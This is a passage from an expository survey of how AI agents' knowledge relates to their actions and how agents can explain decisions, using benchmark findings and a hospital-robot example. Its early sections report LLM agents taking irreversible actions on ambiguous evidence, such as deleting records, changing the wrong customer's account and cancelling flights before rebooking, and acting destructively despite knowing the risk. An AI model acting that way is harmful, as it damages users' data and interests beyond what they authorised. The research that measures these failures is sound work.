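In one set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva and varied what the search tool returned. The actions were irreversible and the user was not there to answer questions, so an agent should never have acted when the search returned two matching records. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents acted.

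| What the search returned | Claim that only one record fits | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only matching record | entailed | 80% | 96–100% |
| the first of two records, with no warning | open | 79% | 93–100% |
| the first of two, with a note that others may match | open | 79% | 3–14% |
| the first of two, with a count of two | refuted | 54% | 0% |
| both records | refuted | 20% | 0% |

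The earlier models often acted even though their evidence refuted the claim. Most could report the correct count when asked about it separately, and several mentioned it in their reasoning just before they acted. Once agents had the count, they needed only one more search to find the second record. The newest models always opened that record. Agents that opened it rarely acted, while about three quarters of those that didn't open it acted.

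The agents chose whether to open the record, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening it made them stop. But when Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. It then acted in less than 5% of runs with two records, but still acted in almost every run with only one.

Telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorise also helped, cutting the earlier models' rate of acting after a count of two matching records from 54% to 9%. It made them act less often even when only one record matched, so some of the improvement was general caution.

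In another set of tasks, the user made a false claim about the record itself, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", when the folder contained one item. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the claim was true acted in only 28% of runs after a count of one item. Without the user's claim, they deleted such records in 67% of runs. But when "There is only one" was added to the requests about matching records, 18 earlier models acted more often after a count of two, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models check claims about the record they are about to act on but trust claims about other records.

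The second row of the table shows a different kind of failure, because even the newest models acted almost as often as when there was only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent may look up gives the same results in both situations, the agent must be as likely to act before asking its first question in one situation as in the other. Their argument is a probabilistic version of the one behind the knowledge of preconditions principle.

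Whether such an agent should have known better depends on the tool's description. The search tool returned only the first match, but its description was the same as that of a tool that lists every match, so an agent that trusted the description had good reason to think there was only one record. Its ignorance is then a better excuse than it would be if a count had shown two records, and whoever wrote the description is at least partly responsible.

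To see what this can do in practice, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode, whom the benchmark's search tool returned first. Thirteen earlier models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth.

Returning both customers reduced these errors but often led agents to reveal one customer's data to the other. The best solution was a tool that required the street address and returned an account only if the address matched. When users were truthful and knew their address, this tool prevented both problems, and agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

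These tests cover only two kinds of claim, and the newest models were given only some of the tests. They also mostly measure errors of acting too readily, which an agent could avoid by never acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both for acting when the agent shouldn't and for failing to act when it should, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failing tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

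The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Some agents refused only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, then found no seat available and told the user the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues did not test the newest models in the table above, which may do better.

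### Knowing that an action is risky and doing it anyway

An agent may also have the relevant knowledge in some sense and still not use it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, took 328 simulated cases in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They used each case for three tests:

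| Test | What the model had to do | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | say whether an action is risky, given a general description | over 98% |
| Identification | say whether the full record of the case contains a risk | 60–88% |
| Execution | continue the task from just before the risky action, without doing anything risky | 5–26% |

The tests probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed the first two tests. Tang and colleagues also chose the cases because agents had already gone wrong in them, which makes a low score on the third test more likely. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in later work, where models that judge moral questions well can still behave destructively as autonomous agents, for example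 under social pressure.

A remedy that Tang and colleagues tried gave better evidence that the models had knowledge they weren't using. Before each action, a second copy of the same model received a general description of the situation and criticised the proposed action. With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided risky actions in 80% of cases instead of 18%, and GPT-4o in 72% instead of 9%. Telling the agent to be careful raised the figures only to 55% and 54%.

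These models usually answered correctly when asked about a risk in general terms, but often did not when the same risk was one detail in a long record. Algorithmic knowledge describes this better than the standard definition of knowledge because it depends on the answers an agent gives.

### What an action reveals about belief

This gap is a problem for Ahrenbach's inference from action to belief. Suppose an agent deletes some files and, when asked separately, answers that deleting them is risky. The axiom that agents act only if they believe an action is safe implies that the agent believed the deletion was safe, but its answer implies that it believed the opposite. Since the logic doesn't allow contradictory beliefs, either the axiom is false for this agent, its answer doesn't express the belief it acted on, or it has no single belief that explains both the deletion and the answer.

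Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one belief can explain both a model's probability estimates and its decisions. They asked models 16 questions about each case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to test the patient for it. They used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict its other answers. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

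The capable models roughly followed a rule of acting when their degree of belief passed a threshold. An observer who sees such a model act can therefore infer that its belief was above the threshold, but not that the model was certain. The observer can then say that the model was confident enough to act given what was at stake, rather than that it believed the action was safe.

However, these were single answers to well-defined questions, and agents that make long series of tool calls may be less consistent. Other kinds of answer may also reveal less about behaviour than stated probabilities do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that how much responsibility agents said they had was largely unrelated to how they compromised with a partner. Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate question.

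How much an action reveals depends on how differently the agent behaves with different evidence. The figures from Zhao and colleagues make it possible to calculate this. Suppose an investigator knows that an agent cancelled a reservation, and considers it equally likely beforehand that the search returned the only matching record or one record with a count of two. The earlier models acted in 80% of runs in the first case and 54% in the second. The probability that the agent saw only one record is then

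0.80 / (0.80 + 0.54) ≈ 0.60,

so the action has told the investigator very little. The newest models never acted after a count of two in these tests, so if one of them cancelled the reservation, it almost certainly hadn't seen such a count.

Even then, the investigator cannot conclude that only one reservation existed, because the newest models also acted when the search left out a second reservation without warning. To tell whether the agent or the search tool was at fault, the investigator has to read the log and check what the tool was able to return.

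## Turning the derivation into an explanation

When a nurse asks why the robot took penicillin from the left cabinet, nobody has to invent a reason, because the derivation already contains one. It yields an explanation with four parts:

1. the rule or goal that called for the action
2. the condition the action needed
3. how the agent came to know that this condition held
4. what the agent would have done otherwise

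The first part comes from the specification, which determines the set ok(a) for each action. The second is the action's knowledge guard. The third comes from working backwards through the plan to find what supplied the knowledge, and the fourth comes from the guards of the other actions.

### The robot's explanation

For taking penicillin from the left cabinet, the four parts look like this in logic:

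| Part | In logic |
|---|---|
| Rule | ¬allergic ∧ left → take from left |
| Condition | K(¬allergic ∧ left) |
| How the robot knew | chart = not allergic, so K ¬allergic; cabinet = full, so K left |
| Otherwise | K allergic → fetch substitute; K(¬allergic ∧ ¬left) → take from right |

In plain English, this becomes:

> The robot has to bring this patient penicillin unless the patient is allergic to it. It may take penicillin from the left cabinet only if it knows that the patient is not allergic and that the penicillin is there. The chart records that the patient is not allergic, and the robot saw the penicillin when it looked in the left cabinet. If the chart had recorded an allergy, the robot would have fetched the substitute. If the left cabinet had been empty, it would have gone to the right one.

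The nurse can check each part separately. If she knows the chart is out of date, she can see the robot followed the right rule but had the wrong information. If the hospital changed its rule last week, she can see the robot is still using the old one.

The translation into English needs care. "The robot found no allergy in the chart" sounds like the third part, but it would also be true if the page on allergies were missing. "The robot knew that the patient was not allergic" would be false if the chart were wrong. It is safer to state what the chart records, because that remains true even if the chart is wrong.

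The explanation doesn't mention the corridor light. Suppose the light was on, so the actual state was s5. We can change one fact at a time and see what the robot should have done instead:

| Fact changed | New state | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic | s1 | fetch substitute |
| The penicillin is in the right cabinet | s7 | take from right |
| The light is off | s6 | take from left |

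Changing the light makes no difference to the action. If the explanation mentioned the light, the nurse might conclude that the robot can't find penicillin in the dark. If the robot's camera needed light, that conclusion would be correct, and the light would belong in the third part.

### What makes a high-level explanation true

The robot's raw records contain wheel speeds, camera images and gripper positions, rather than simple terms like "take from left". An explanation is *high-level* if it describes these records in a smaller vocabulary, and an engineer has to define how that vocabulary corresponds to them.

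Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, start with a high-level and a low-level description of the same agent. A *refinement mapping* connects them. It gives each high-level action a program of low-level actions that carries it out, and each high-level fact a low-level condition under which it is true. In their example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café:

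| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| deliver the shipment | unload it, then get a signature |
| the shipment is delivered | someone has unloaded it and signed for it |
| take route A | take a road to location L1, then another road from there |
| the shipment has priority | the weather is bad or it is an express shipment |

The high-level description is a *sound abstraction* if everything the low-level description allows has a high-level counterpart that matches it step by step. Two situations match if they agree on every high-level fact and allow the same high-level actions, and if each of these actions leads to situations that match again. To prove soundness, an engineer has to show three things:

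- Every high-level fact about the starting situation is true at the low level when translated.
- The translated precondition of a high-level action holds exactly when the agent can carry out the action's program.
- The program changes the translated facts exactly as the high-level description predicts.

The second and third must hold after any sequence of high-level actions, not just at the start.

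With a sound abstraction, if the high-level description implies that a plan will reach its goal, the agent can carry out the plan in at least one way that reaches it. Different ways of carrying out the same high-level actions also have the same high-level effects. An explanation can therefore describe the agent taking route A, then route C, and delivering the shipment, without listing the roads.

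Soundness does not guarantee that everything the high-level description allows is actually possible. In the example, priority shipments can't use route B, but the high-level description doesn't specify whether this shipment has priority, so it allows the agent to have taken route B instead of C. The low-level description specifies that this is an express shipment, which rules out route B. The statement "It could also have gone by route B" would therefore be false.

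To exclude such errors, the abstraction must also be *complete*, meaning that everything the high-level description allows has a low-level counterpart. Here, adding that the shipment has priority and listing all the routes is enough. Completeness matters most for the fourth part of an explanation. Before an engineer lets the robot claim that it would have gone to the right cabinet, they should check that the robot can open that cabinet.

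Completeness without soundness causes the opposite error. Suppose the high-level description assumes that the robot's badge is inactive and concludes that it can never open the drug safe. If the low-level description leaves open whether the badge is active, the robot may still be able to open the safe.

### Mappings that mislead

A mapping can mislead by using one word for two things. Banihashemi and colleagues mention a standard example with two rules: Japanese cars are reliable, and European cars are fast. If we replace both terms with "foreign car", it follows that European cars are reliable.

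The same mistake could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose an engineer simplifies the robot's explanations by calling both penicillin and its substitute "the antibiotic". Allergic patients can safely take the substitute, so the robot might say they can safely take "the antibiotic". A nurse could reasonably think this includes penicillin. The third check would reveal the problem if the high-level vocabulary included harm to the patient, because only one of the two ways of giving "the antibiotic" harms an allergic patient.

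A mapping can also give one series of movements two descriptions. Suppose it contains these two programs:

- look in the left cabinet: open the left door, photograph the shelf
- take from left: open the left door, photograph the shelf, grasp a box, close the door

After the robot has opened the door and photographed the shelf, its log fits both a finished look and an unfinished attempt to take penicillin. Banihashemi and colleagues give three conditions that together guarantee that a completed series of movements has only one high-level description. First, the movements that complete one high-level action must never also begin or complete a different one. Second, once an action is finished, further movements must not count as part of it. Third, every high-level action must involve at least one movement. The engineer can meet the first condition by making the robot close the door at the end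 of each look.

Finally, the vocabulary may be too small. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) gives conditions under which a program can work out a sound and complete high-level description from the mapping. One is that low-level situations with the same high-level description must allow the same high-level actions. If the cabinet door sometimes jams but the vocabulary has no word for this, "take from left" will be possible in some situations and impossible in others with the same description. The robot then can't use that vocabulary to explain why it came back without the penicillin.

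### Which belief triggered this plan?

Once the vocabulary is settled, the engineer can choose between several methods of producing explanations. They answer different questions and need different information:

| Question | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which belief triggered this plan? | agent logs | a record of the agent's beliefs and choices of plan |
| What made this happen? | causal analysis | a model of how facts and events depend on one another |
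| What would have had to be different? | counterfactual plans | descriptions of the possible actions and a way to compare plans |

Logs are most useful for a *belief-desire-intention agent*. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. It uses its beliefs to choose between plans, which engineers usually write in advance. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design in which all of a robot's information passes through such an agent and a component that builds explanations, so both have access to everything that could have influenced a decision.

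Their example is a rover that measures radiation at several points in a nuclear waste store. While the rover is travelling from point A to B, its sensors detect an obstacle, and it goes to C instead. When the operator asks why, the explainer finds the belief that changed the plan. It answers that there is an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could add a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is real.

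The explainer can also answer questions about actions the rover has not taken. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point, the explainer has the agent test the instruction without moving. The plan fails because the point is too close to a drum of waste, and the explainer gives this as the reason. Most agents would need software changes to allow such trial runs. Luckcuck and colleagues present only a design for the system.

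A belief that triggers a plan is only part of the reason for it. Suppose the hospital robot reads the chart and ten minutes later sees penicillin in the left cabinet. The belief about the cabinet triggers the plan to take the penicillin, but the belief from the chart is more important to the patient. The rover's answer is incomplete too, because the obstacle explains why it didn't go to B but not why it chose C over some other point.

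A log also covers only one course of events, so it can't show what the agent would have done in another. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that for agents written in the language GWENDOLEN, a model checker can examine the code that will actually run. An engineer could use the checker to prove that the agent never starts taking penicillin without believing that the patient is not allergic. Such a proof would support the fourth part of the explanation, which the log can't support.

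### What made this happen?

The simplest test for a cause comes from law. A is a *but-for cause* of B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced B anyway. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw is not a but-for cause, although most people would say that it caused the bottle to shatter.

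Halpern and Pass describe a definition by Halpern and Pearl that solves this problem. A is a cause of B if:

- A and B both happened.
- There is a fact C, true in the actual situation, such that if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened.
- A contains nothing superfluous.

For Suzy's throw, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold this fixed and take away her throw, the bottle stays intact. The same approach doesn't work for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, but it hit.

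The robot's explanations can have the same problem. Suppose the chart records an allergy and the robot goes to the fridge. If the chart had been blank, the robot would have asked a nurse, who would have told it about the allergy. The chart entry is not a but-for cause of the trip to the fridge, since the robot would have gone anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the nurse told it nothing, the robot would not have gone without the entry, so the entry is the cause.

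Halpern and Pearl's original definition doesn't apply to beliefs. Halpern and Pass extend it to any model that specifies what would be true if something else were different, including models that represent beliefs. We can then ask whether the robot went to the fridge because it believed the patient was allergic.

A cause is not always a useful explanation, because the person asking may already know about it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define explanation relative to the situations that a person considers possible, much like an evidence set. A fact explains an event to this person if it meets four conditions:

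1. The event happened in every situation the person considers possible.
2. In each of these situations where the fact is true, it is enough to cause the event.
3. No part of the fact would be enough by itself.
4. The person considers the fact possible but doesn't already know it.

For example, suppose a nurse who knows the robot's program sees it go to the fridge. If the robot goes there both when a chart records an allergy and when a chart is missing, "the chart records an allergy" explains the trip to her. If it goes there only for recorded allergies, she already knows the reason, so by this definition there is nothing to explain.

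A nurse who doesn't know the program needs a different explanation, one that depends on what the nurse already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear what asbestos does. Similarly, a new nurse who has read the chart may need only the first part of the robot's explanation, the rule, while an experienced colleague may need only the third.

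To find out how the agent got its knowledge, we have to trace causes back through a series of actions. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) uses definitions from Khan's earlier work with Lespérance. The *primary cause* of an effect is the action that made it true, if no later action undid the effect. An earlier action is an *indirect cause* if it made the primary cause possible or created a condition that the primary cause needed to produce the effect.

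The effect can be a piece of knowledge, so we can apply these definitions to K(¬allergic ∧ left). If the robot reads the chart and then looks in the left cabinet, looking is the primary cause of this knowledge. Reading the chart is an indirect cause, because without it, the robot would have learned only where the penicillin was. If the order were reversed, reading the chart would be the primary cause. Which action is primary depends on their order, not their importance, so the explanation should include both.

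Khan extends the method to intentions. In the main example, a controller warns a drone about a thunderstorm at one location and asks it to visit another, and the drone flies there. The primary cause of its arrival is that it flew there, which is true but useless as an explanation. A more useful explanation traces the drone's intention to visit the place back to its cause, the controller's request. This requires a separate program to recognise which intention was behind the flight. Khan treats that program as a black box, so the explanation is only as reliable as the program's output.

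An agent can also know that something happened without knowing its cause. Suppose a nurse swipes her card and types a code, and the drug fridge unlocks. Some fridges unlock after the card and others only after the code, and she doesn't know which kind this is. She knows the fridge is unlocked, but she knows what unlocked it only if the same action did so in every state of her evidence set. If she had seen a green light after swiping the card, she would know that the card unlocked it.

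### What would have had to be different?

Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, explains an outcome by finding a similar plan with the opposite outcome. In Belle's examples, fragile objects break when a robot drops them, and the robot can make an object fragile by cooling it very quickly. If the robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, the object doesn't break. The counterfactual explanation is the plan "pick up, cool, drop", which would have broken the object.

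The result depends on how we measure the similarity between plans. In another example, the robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it. Belle measures distance by the difference in length between two plans, and gives "pick up, drop" as the closest plan that leaves the object broken. But "pick up, drop, pick up again" also leaves it broken and is as long as the original, so by this measure it is closer. Belle's second measure, which compares how many kinds of fact the plans involve, doesn't exclude it either. Counting the actions one has to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other would be better, because unrelated plans of equal length would no longer have a distance of zero.

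Belle also covers agents that lack information. Suppose the robot drops an object without knowing that it is made of glass. The object breaks, but the robot doesn't know this. It would have known if it had tested the material before dropping the object, or if someone had told it that the object was glass.

The hospital robot could use the same method to explain why it has not done something. Suppose it has seen penicillin in the left cabinet but has not taken any, because it hasn't read the chart. It could explain that it must read the chart or learn from somebody that the patient is not allergic before it is allowed to take any. The nurse can see from this explanation how to help, which would not be clear from a list of the robot's beliefs.

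Counterfactual plans are less suited to the fourth part of the explanation for taking penicillin. That part describes what the robot would have done if the facts had been different, and choosing another plan can't change whether a patient is allergic.

### Shortening a proof to a reason

A full proof that the robot acted correctly may use dozens of facts, but most people want one or two. We can shorten the proof by keeping only the conditions whose failure would have changed the action. This removes the light and keeps the allergy and the location. However, this method fails when two facts support the same conclusion.

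Suppose a laboratory result also shows that the patient is not allergic. If only the laboratory result or only the chart entry had been missing, the robot would still have taken the penicillin. The rule therefore removes both, and the only remaining reason is that the penicillin was in the left cabinet, which isn't enough to justify giving it to anyone.

The solution is to remove facts one at a time and check after each removal whether the remaining facts still justify the action, that is, whether the evidence set still lies inside ok(take from left). If they don't, the removed fact has to go back in.

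| Fact to remove | Evidence set without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | s5, s6 | leave out |
| Chart entry | s5, s6 | leave out |
| Laboratory result | s1, s2, s5, s6 | keep |
| Penicillin seen in the left cabinet | s5 to s8 | keep |

The remaining reason is *minimal*, because removing anything else would make it insufficient. The procedure needs only one check per fact. If we had tried to remove the laboratory result before the chart entry, we would have kept the chart entry instead, so this action has two minimal reasons. A minimal reason may not be the shortest. If a pharmacist had sent one message confirming both the allergy status and the location, that message alone would be enough, but the procedure would not find this shorter reason if it removed the message first.

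*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a forest fire to distinguish two minimal reasons from one reason with two parts. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, each is an explanation by itself. If the fire needs both, only the two together are an explanation.

We can often shorten a reason further by asking what the person wants to compare the action with. We can answer "Why the left cabinet and not the right one?" with only the location, and "Why penicillin and not the substitute?" with only the allergy status. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's definition to such questions by replacing ordinary causes with contrastive ones.

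*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole plans. A robot compares two plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and explains only what differs between them. If both routes to the ward cost the same but one is faster, the robot mentions only the time. Its explanations were shorter than those of an earlier method that also included what the plans had in common.

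### Choosing between minimal reasons

Some conditions pass every test so far and still make poor reasons. The robot would not have taken the penicillin if its battery had been flat, but nobody would accept "because the battery was charged" as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition rules out this explanation for someone who already knows that the battery was charged, but we need another way to rule it out for someone who doesn't.

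Halpern and Pearl discuss a measure from Gärdenfors called *explanatory power*, which is how probable the fact would have made the event before anyone observed the event. Suppose the battery is charged 99% of the time, independently of the other facts, and all eight states are equally likely. The robot then takes penicillin from the left cabinet with probability 0.2475. The table shows how this probability changes given various facts.

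| Known fact | Probability of taking penicillin from the left |
|---|---|
| The light is on | 0.2475 |
| The battery is charged | 0.25 |
| The patient is not allergic | 0.495 |
| The penicillin is in the left cabinet | 0.495 |
| The patient is not allergic and the penicillin is in the left cabinet | 0.99 |

The battery hardly raises the probability, so it has almost no explanatory power. The allergy status and the location together explain nearly everything. In a hospital where robots often ran out of power, the battery would rank much higher on this measure and would be worth mentioning.

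Halpern and Pearl also compare explanations by how likely they are to be true and by their *goodness*, which is how likely they are to have caused the event if they are true. In their example, Victoria has a tan, and she may have been to the Canary Islands or to a tanning salon. If she went to the islands, there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, so "she went to the Canary Islands" has a goodness of 0.9. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is more complete and has a goodness of 1, but the added detail makes it less likely to be true.

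These probabilities help an observer who has to guess why the robot acted. The robot can instead check its log and program to see which facts it used. Suppose it had both the chart entry and the laboratory result, but its program looks at laboratory results only when the chart is missing. The procedure for shortening proofs might keep either fact. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the chart entry is the cause if we hold fixed that the program did not look at the laboratory result. The robot should therefore give the chart entry as its reason, even if the nurse would find the laboratory result more convincing.

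## Fitting an explanation to its listener and testing it

Suppose a nurse believes that the penicillin is in the right-hand cabinet. She sees the robot open the left-hand one and asks why. The robot could answer that the patient is not allergic, so penicillin is the correct medicine. This answer is true and part of the derivation, but she already knew it and still thinks the robot has opened the wrong cabinet.

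To choose what to tell her, the robot needs a *listener model*, a description of what she probably believes about the robot and its task. People who work together often understand the same task differently. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams mention ad-hoc teams whose members follow different conventions, and constraints only some members know about.

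### Finding the smallest change

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed explaining plans through *model reconciliation* in 2017. The agent compares its own model with the listener model and looks for the smallest change to the listener model after which the plan makes sense. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes an explanation as a set of single changes that bring features of the robot's model into the person's model.

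Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, define this in logic. Let A be the list of sentences in the agent's model, N the list in the listener model, and φ the fact to explain, such as "the robot takes the penicillin from the left cabinet". The procedure is then:

1. Check that φ follows from A but not from N. If it already follows from N, the listener doesn't need an explanation.
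2. Find a set X of sentences in A that together imply φ.
3. Add X to N, and remove whatever in N contradicts it. Check that φ follows from the result.
4. If several sets pass, choose the one with the lowest cost.

The cost can be the number of sentences in X, the number that are new to the listener, or their total length. Here we count only new sentences.

The nurse's model differs from the robot's in one line:

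| | Robot's model | Nurse's model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | not allergic | not allergic |
| Penicillin | in the left cabinet | in the right cabinet |
| Rules for choosing the medicine and the cabinet | as in the robot's program | the same |

Her model implies that the robot should go to the right-hand cabinet. The set X contains the patient's allergy status, the location of the penicillin and the rule for taking it from the left-hand cabinet. Only the location is new to her, and it contradicts what she believes. The robot should therefore tell her that the penicillin is in the left-hand cabinet, not the right-hand one.

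Other nurses need different explanations of the same action:

| The nurse's mistake | What she expects | What she needs to hear |
|---|---|---|
| The penicillin is in the right cabinet | take from right | It is in the left cabinet. |
| The patient is allergic | fetch substitute | The patient is not allergic. |
| Both of these | fetch substitute | Both facts |

With larger models, trying every possible set takes too long. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) gives a faster search. For the nurse who makes both mistakes, the algorithm first removes her beliefs that conflict with the robot's model, which leaves only the rules. It then tries the smallest possible explanation, which is to add nothing. This fails, and the algorithm determines that every explanation must include the location. It tries the location alone, which fails because she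 no longer has a view on the allergy, so every explanation must also include the allergy status. It then tries both facts together, and this works. Each attempt is the smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far, so the first one that works is the smallest explanation.

An explanation may have to state which beliefs the listener should drop as well as which to add. "The penicillin is in the left cabinet" does both, because in this model the penicillin can't be in two places. But suppose the nurse also believes that the robot must not open the left cabinet on Sundays. The algorithm removes this belief from the listener model because it conflicts with the robot's rules, but the nurse will keep believing it unless the robot tells her it is false.

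### A convincing reason that the agent did not use

A small change to the listener model may not give the agent's own reason. Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that Monday's deliveries always go in the left cabinet. If the robot tells her that the penicillin arrived on Monday, she will conclude that it is in the left cabinet. The robot's statement is true, but she now expects the correct action only because of her mistaken belief. Step 2 excludes this explanation because it requires the robot's sentences to imply φ without relying on the listener's beliefs.

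Step 2 can still select a reason that the robot did not use, such as the laboratory result in the earlier example, if the nurse already knows it, because a known reason adds nothing to the cost. The engineer can prevent this by restricting A to the facts and rules that the program used on this occasion.

Vasileiou and colleagues also assume that the agent's model is correct and complete, so only the listener can be wrong. Belle allows the user to correct the agent's model. For example, if a nurse has just moved the penicillin to the right-hand cabinet, she should correct the robot. The robot should therefore also say how it got its information, such as by seeing the penicillin in the left-hand cabinet at 10:05, so that she can tell which of them is out of date.

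The listener model can be wrong too. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) notes that the agent has only an approximation of what the person believes. If the robot tells a nurse about the cabinets when she is worried about an allergy, its explanation will be correct but won't address her concern.

The simplest way to find out is to ask what she expected. If she expected the robot to go to the right cabinet, she is probably mistaken about the location. If she expected it to fetch the substitute, she probably thinks the patient is allergic, and she may also be wrong about the location. After correcting her about the allergy, the robot can ask again. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a similar process in which the person proposes a plan, the agent explains why it won't work, and the person updates their model and tries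 again, until they have no more plans to propose.

### Telling the listener or changing the world

A robot can also resolve a disagreement by acting. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, give an example close to the nurse's. Bob needs a medical kit and plans to fetch it from room A, but Alice, a robot, believes it is in room B. She can tell Bob that the kit is not in room A, so that he realises his plan won't work, or she can carry the kit to room A so that his plan works.

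Shvo and colleagues define a *discrepancy* as a case where one agent thinks that it and another agent don't share the same view about whether a plan would work. A planning program then looks for actions that would make their views match. A robot could resolve a discrepancy about its own plan by ruining the plan, since everyone would then agree that it won't work. So when the robot is explaining its plan, the solution must leave the plan intact.

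Changing the world can also create new misunderstandings. If the robot moved the penicillin to the right cabinet to suit one nurse, everyone who had known where it was would be wrong. Shvo and colleagues point out that their basic definition doesn't consider other agents' plans, though an engineer can add a constraint that protects those plans.

Their method also handles beliefs about beliefs. In the example, Mary wrongly thinks that Bob believes the kit is in room B, so she can't understand why he is walking to room A. She is right about where the kit is, so Alice has to tell her what Bob believes. The running time of such reasoning grows quickly. In a search-and-rescue domain, the program took about 2 seconds to resolve a discrepancy between two agents, but about 26 minutes with five agents and beliefs nested five deep.

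### Whether such explanations help people

Vasileiou and colleagues tested model reconciliation on 100 people recruited online. Each had to plan how a truck could deliver a package from one city to another. The researchers told them that the truck used 1 gallon of fuel per mile. At that rate it could drive straight to its destination, but it actually used 2 gallons per mile and had to refuel on the way.

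The researchers excluded people who failed to make a valid plan with the figures they had, or whose plan needed no explanation, which left 72 participants. They used animations and text to show one group what went wrong with the plan. They told the control group only which actions were wrong.

| Group | Participants | Corrected their plan |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 35 | 32 (91%) |
| Without explanation | 37 | 9 (24%) |

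The group with the explanation also answered 6 of 8 comprehension questions correctly on average. The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the missing fact helped beyond pointing out the mistake. But the researchers had planted the false belief themselves, so they knew the listener model exactly, which a hospital robot would not. They also wrote the text of the explanation by hand.

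Shvo and colleagues had 40 people play members of an emergency response team. In the first scenario, participants heard that the supply tent was at the east end of the base, but it was at the west end. None made a valid plan before a virtual assistant corrected them, and all 40 did afterwards. In the second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%.

The study had no control group, and the false information was meant to make people fail at first. The results show that the assistant's messages contained what people needed, but any message with the same facts might have worked as well.

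Both studies measured what people could do after an explanation, which is better evidence than asking whether they liked it. But a false explanation could also lead a nurse to predict the robot's next action correctly, so neither study can establish that an explanation is true, which needs a separate test.

### Testing an explanation of a known program

If the robot runs the program described earlier, an engineer can test an explanation by using it to predict the robot's action in each of the eight states. The table shows these predictions for four explanations of why the robot took penicillin from the left cabinet in state s5.

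| Explanation | Correct predictions | Wrong in |
|---|---|---|
| It fetches the substitute for allergic patients. Otherwise, it goes to the cabinet that holds the penicillin. | 8 of 8 | none |
| It always goes to the cabinet that holds the penicillin. | 4 of 8 | s1 to s4 |
| It fetches the substitute for allergic patients. Otherwise, it goes to the left cabinet. | 6 of 8 | s7, s8 |
| It fetches the substitute for allergic patients. Otherwise, it goes left if the corridor light is on and right if it is off. | 6 of 8 | s6, s7 |

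All four predict the action the nurse saw, so one observation can't tell them apart.

The second test changes a fact that the explanation doesn't mention. The first explanation passes, because switching the light on or off doesn't change the robot's action in any of the eight states. When the engineer can check every state, the result of this test follows from the first. With 30 facts there are too many states to check, so changing unmentioned facts is a good way to look for missing reasons. The engineer should sometimes change several at once, in case two facts back each other up, as the chart entry and the laboratory result did.

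Every fact that the explanation does mention should make a difference somewhere, as the allergy status and the location do.

These tests still can't separate two similar statements:

- If the patient had been allergic, the robot would have fetched the substitute.
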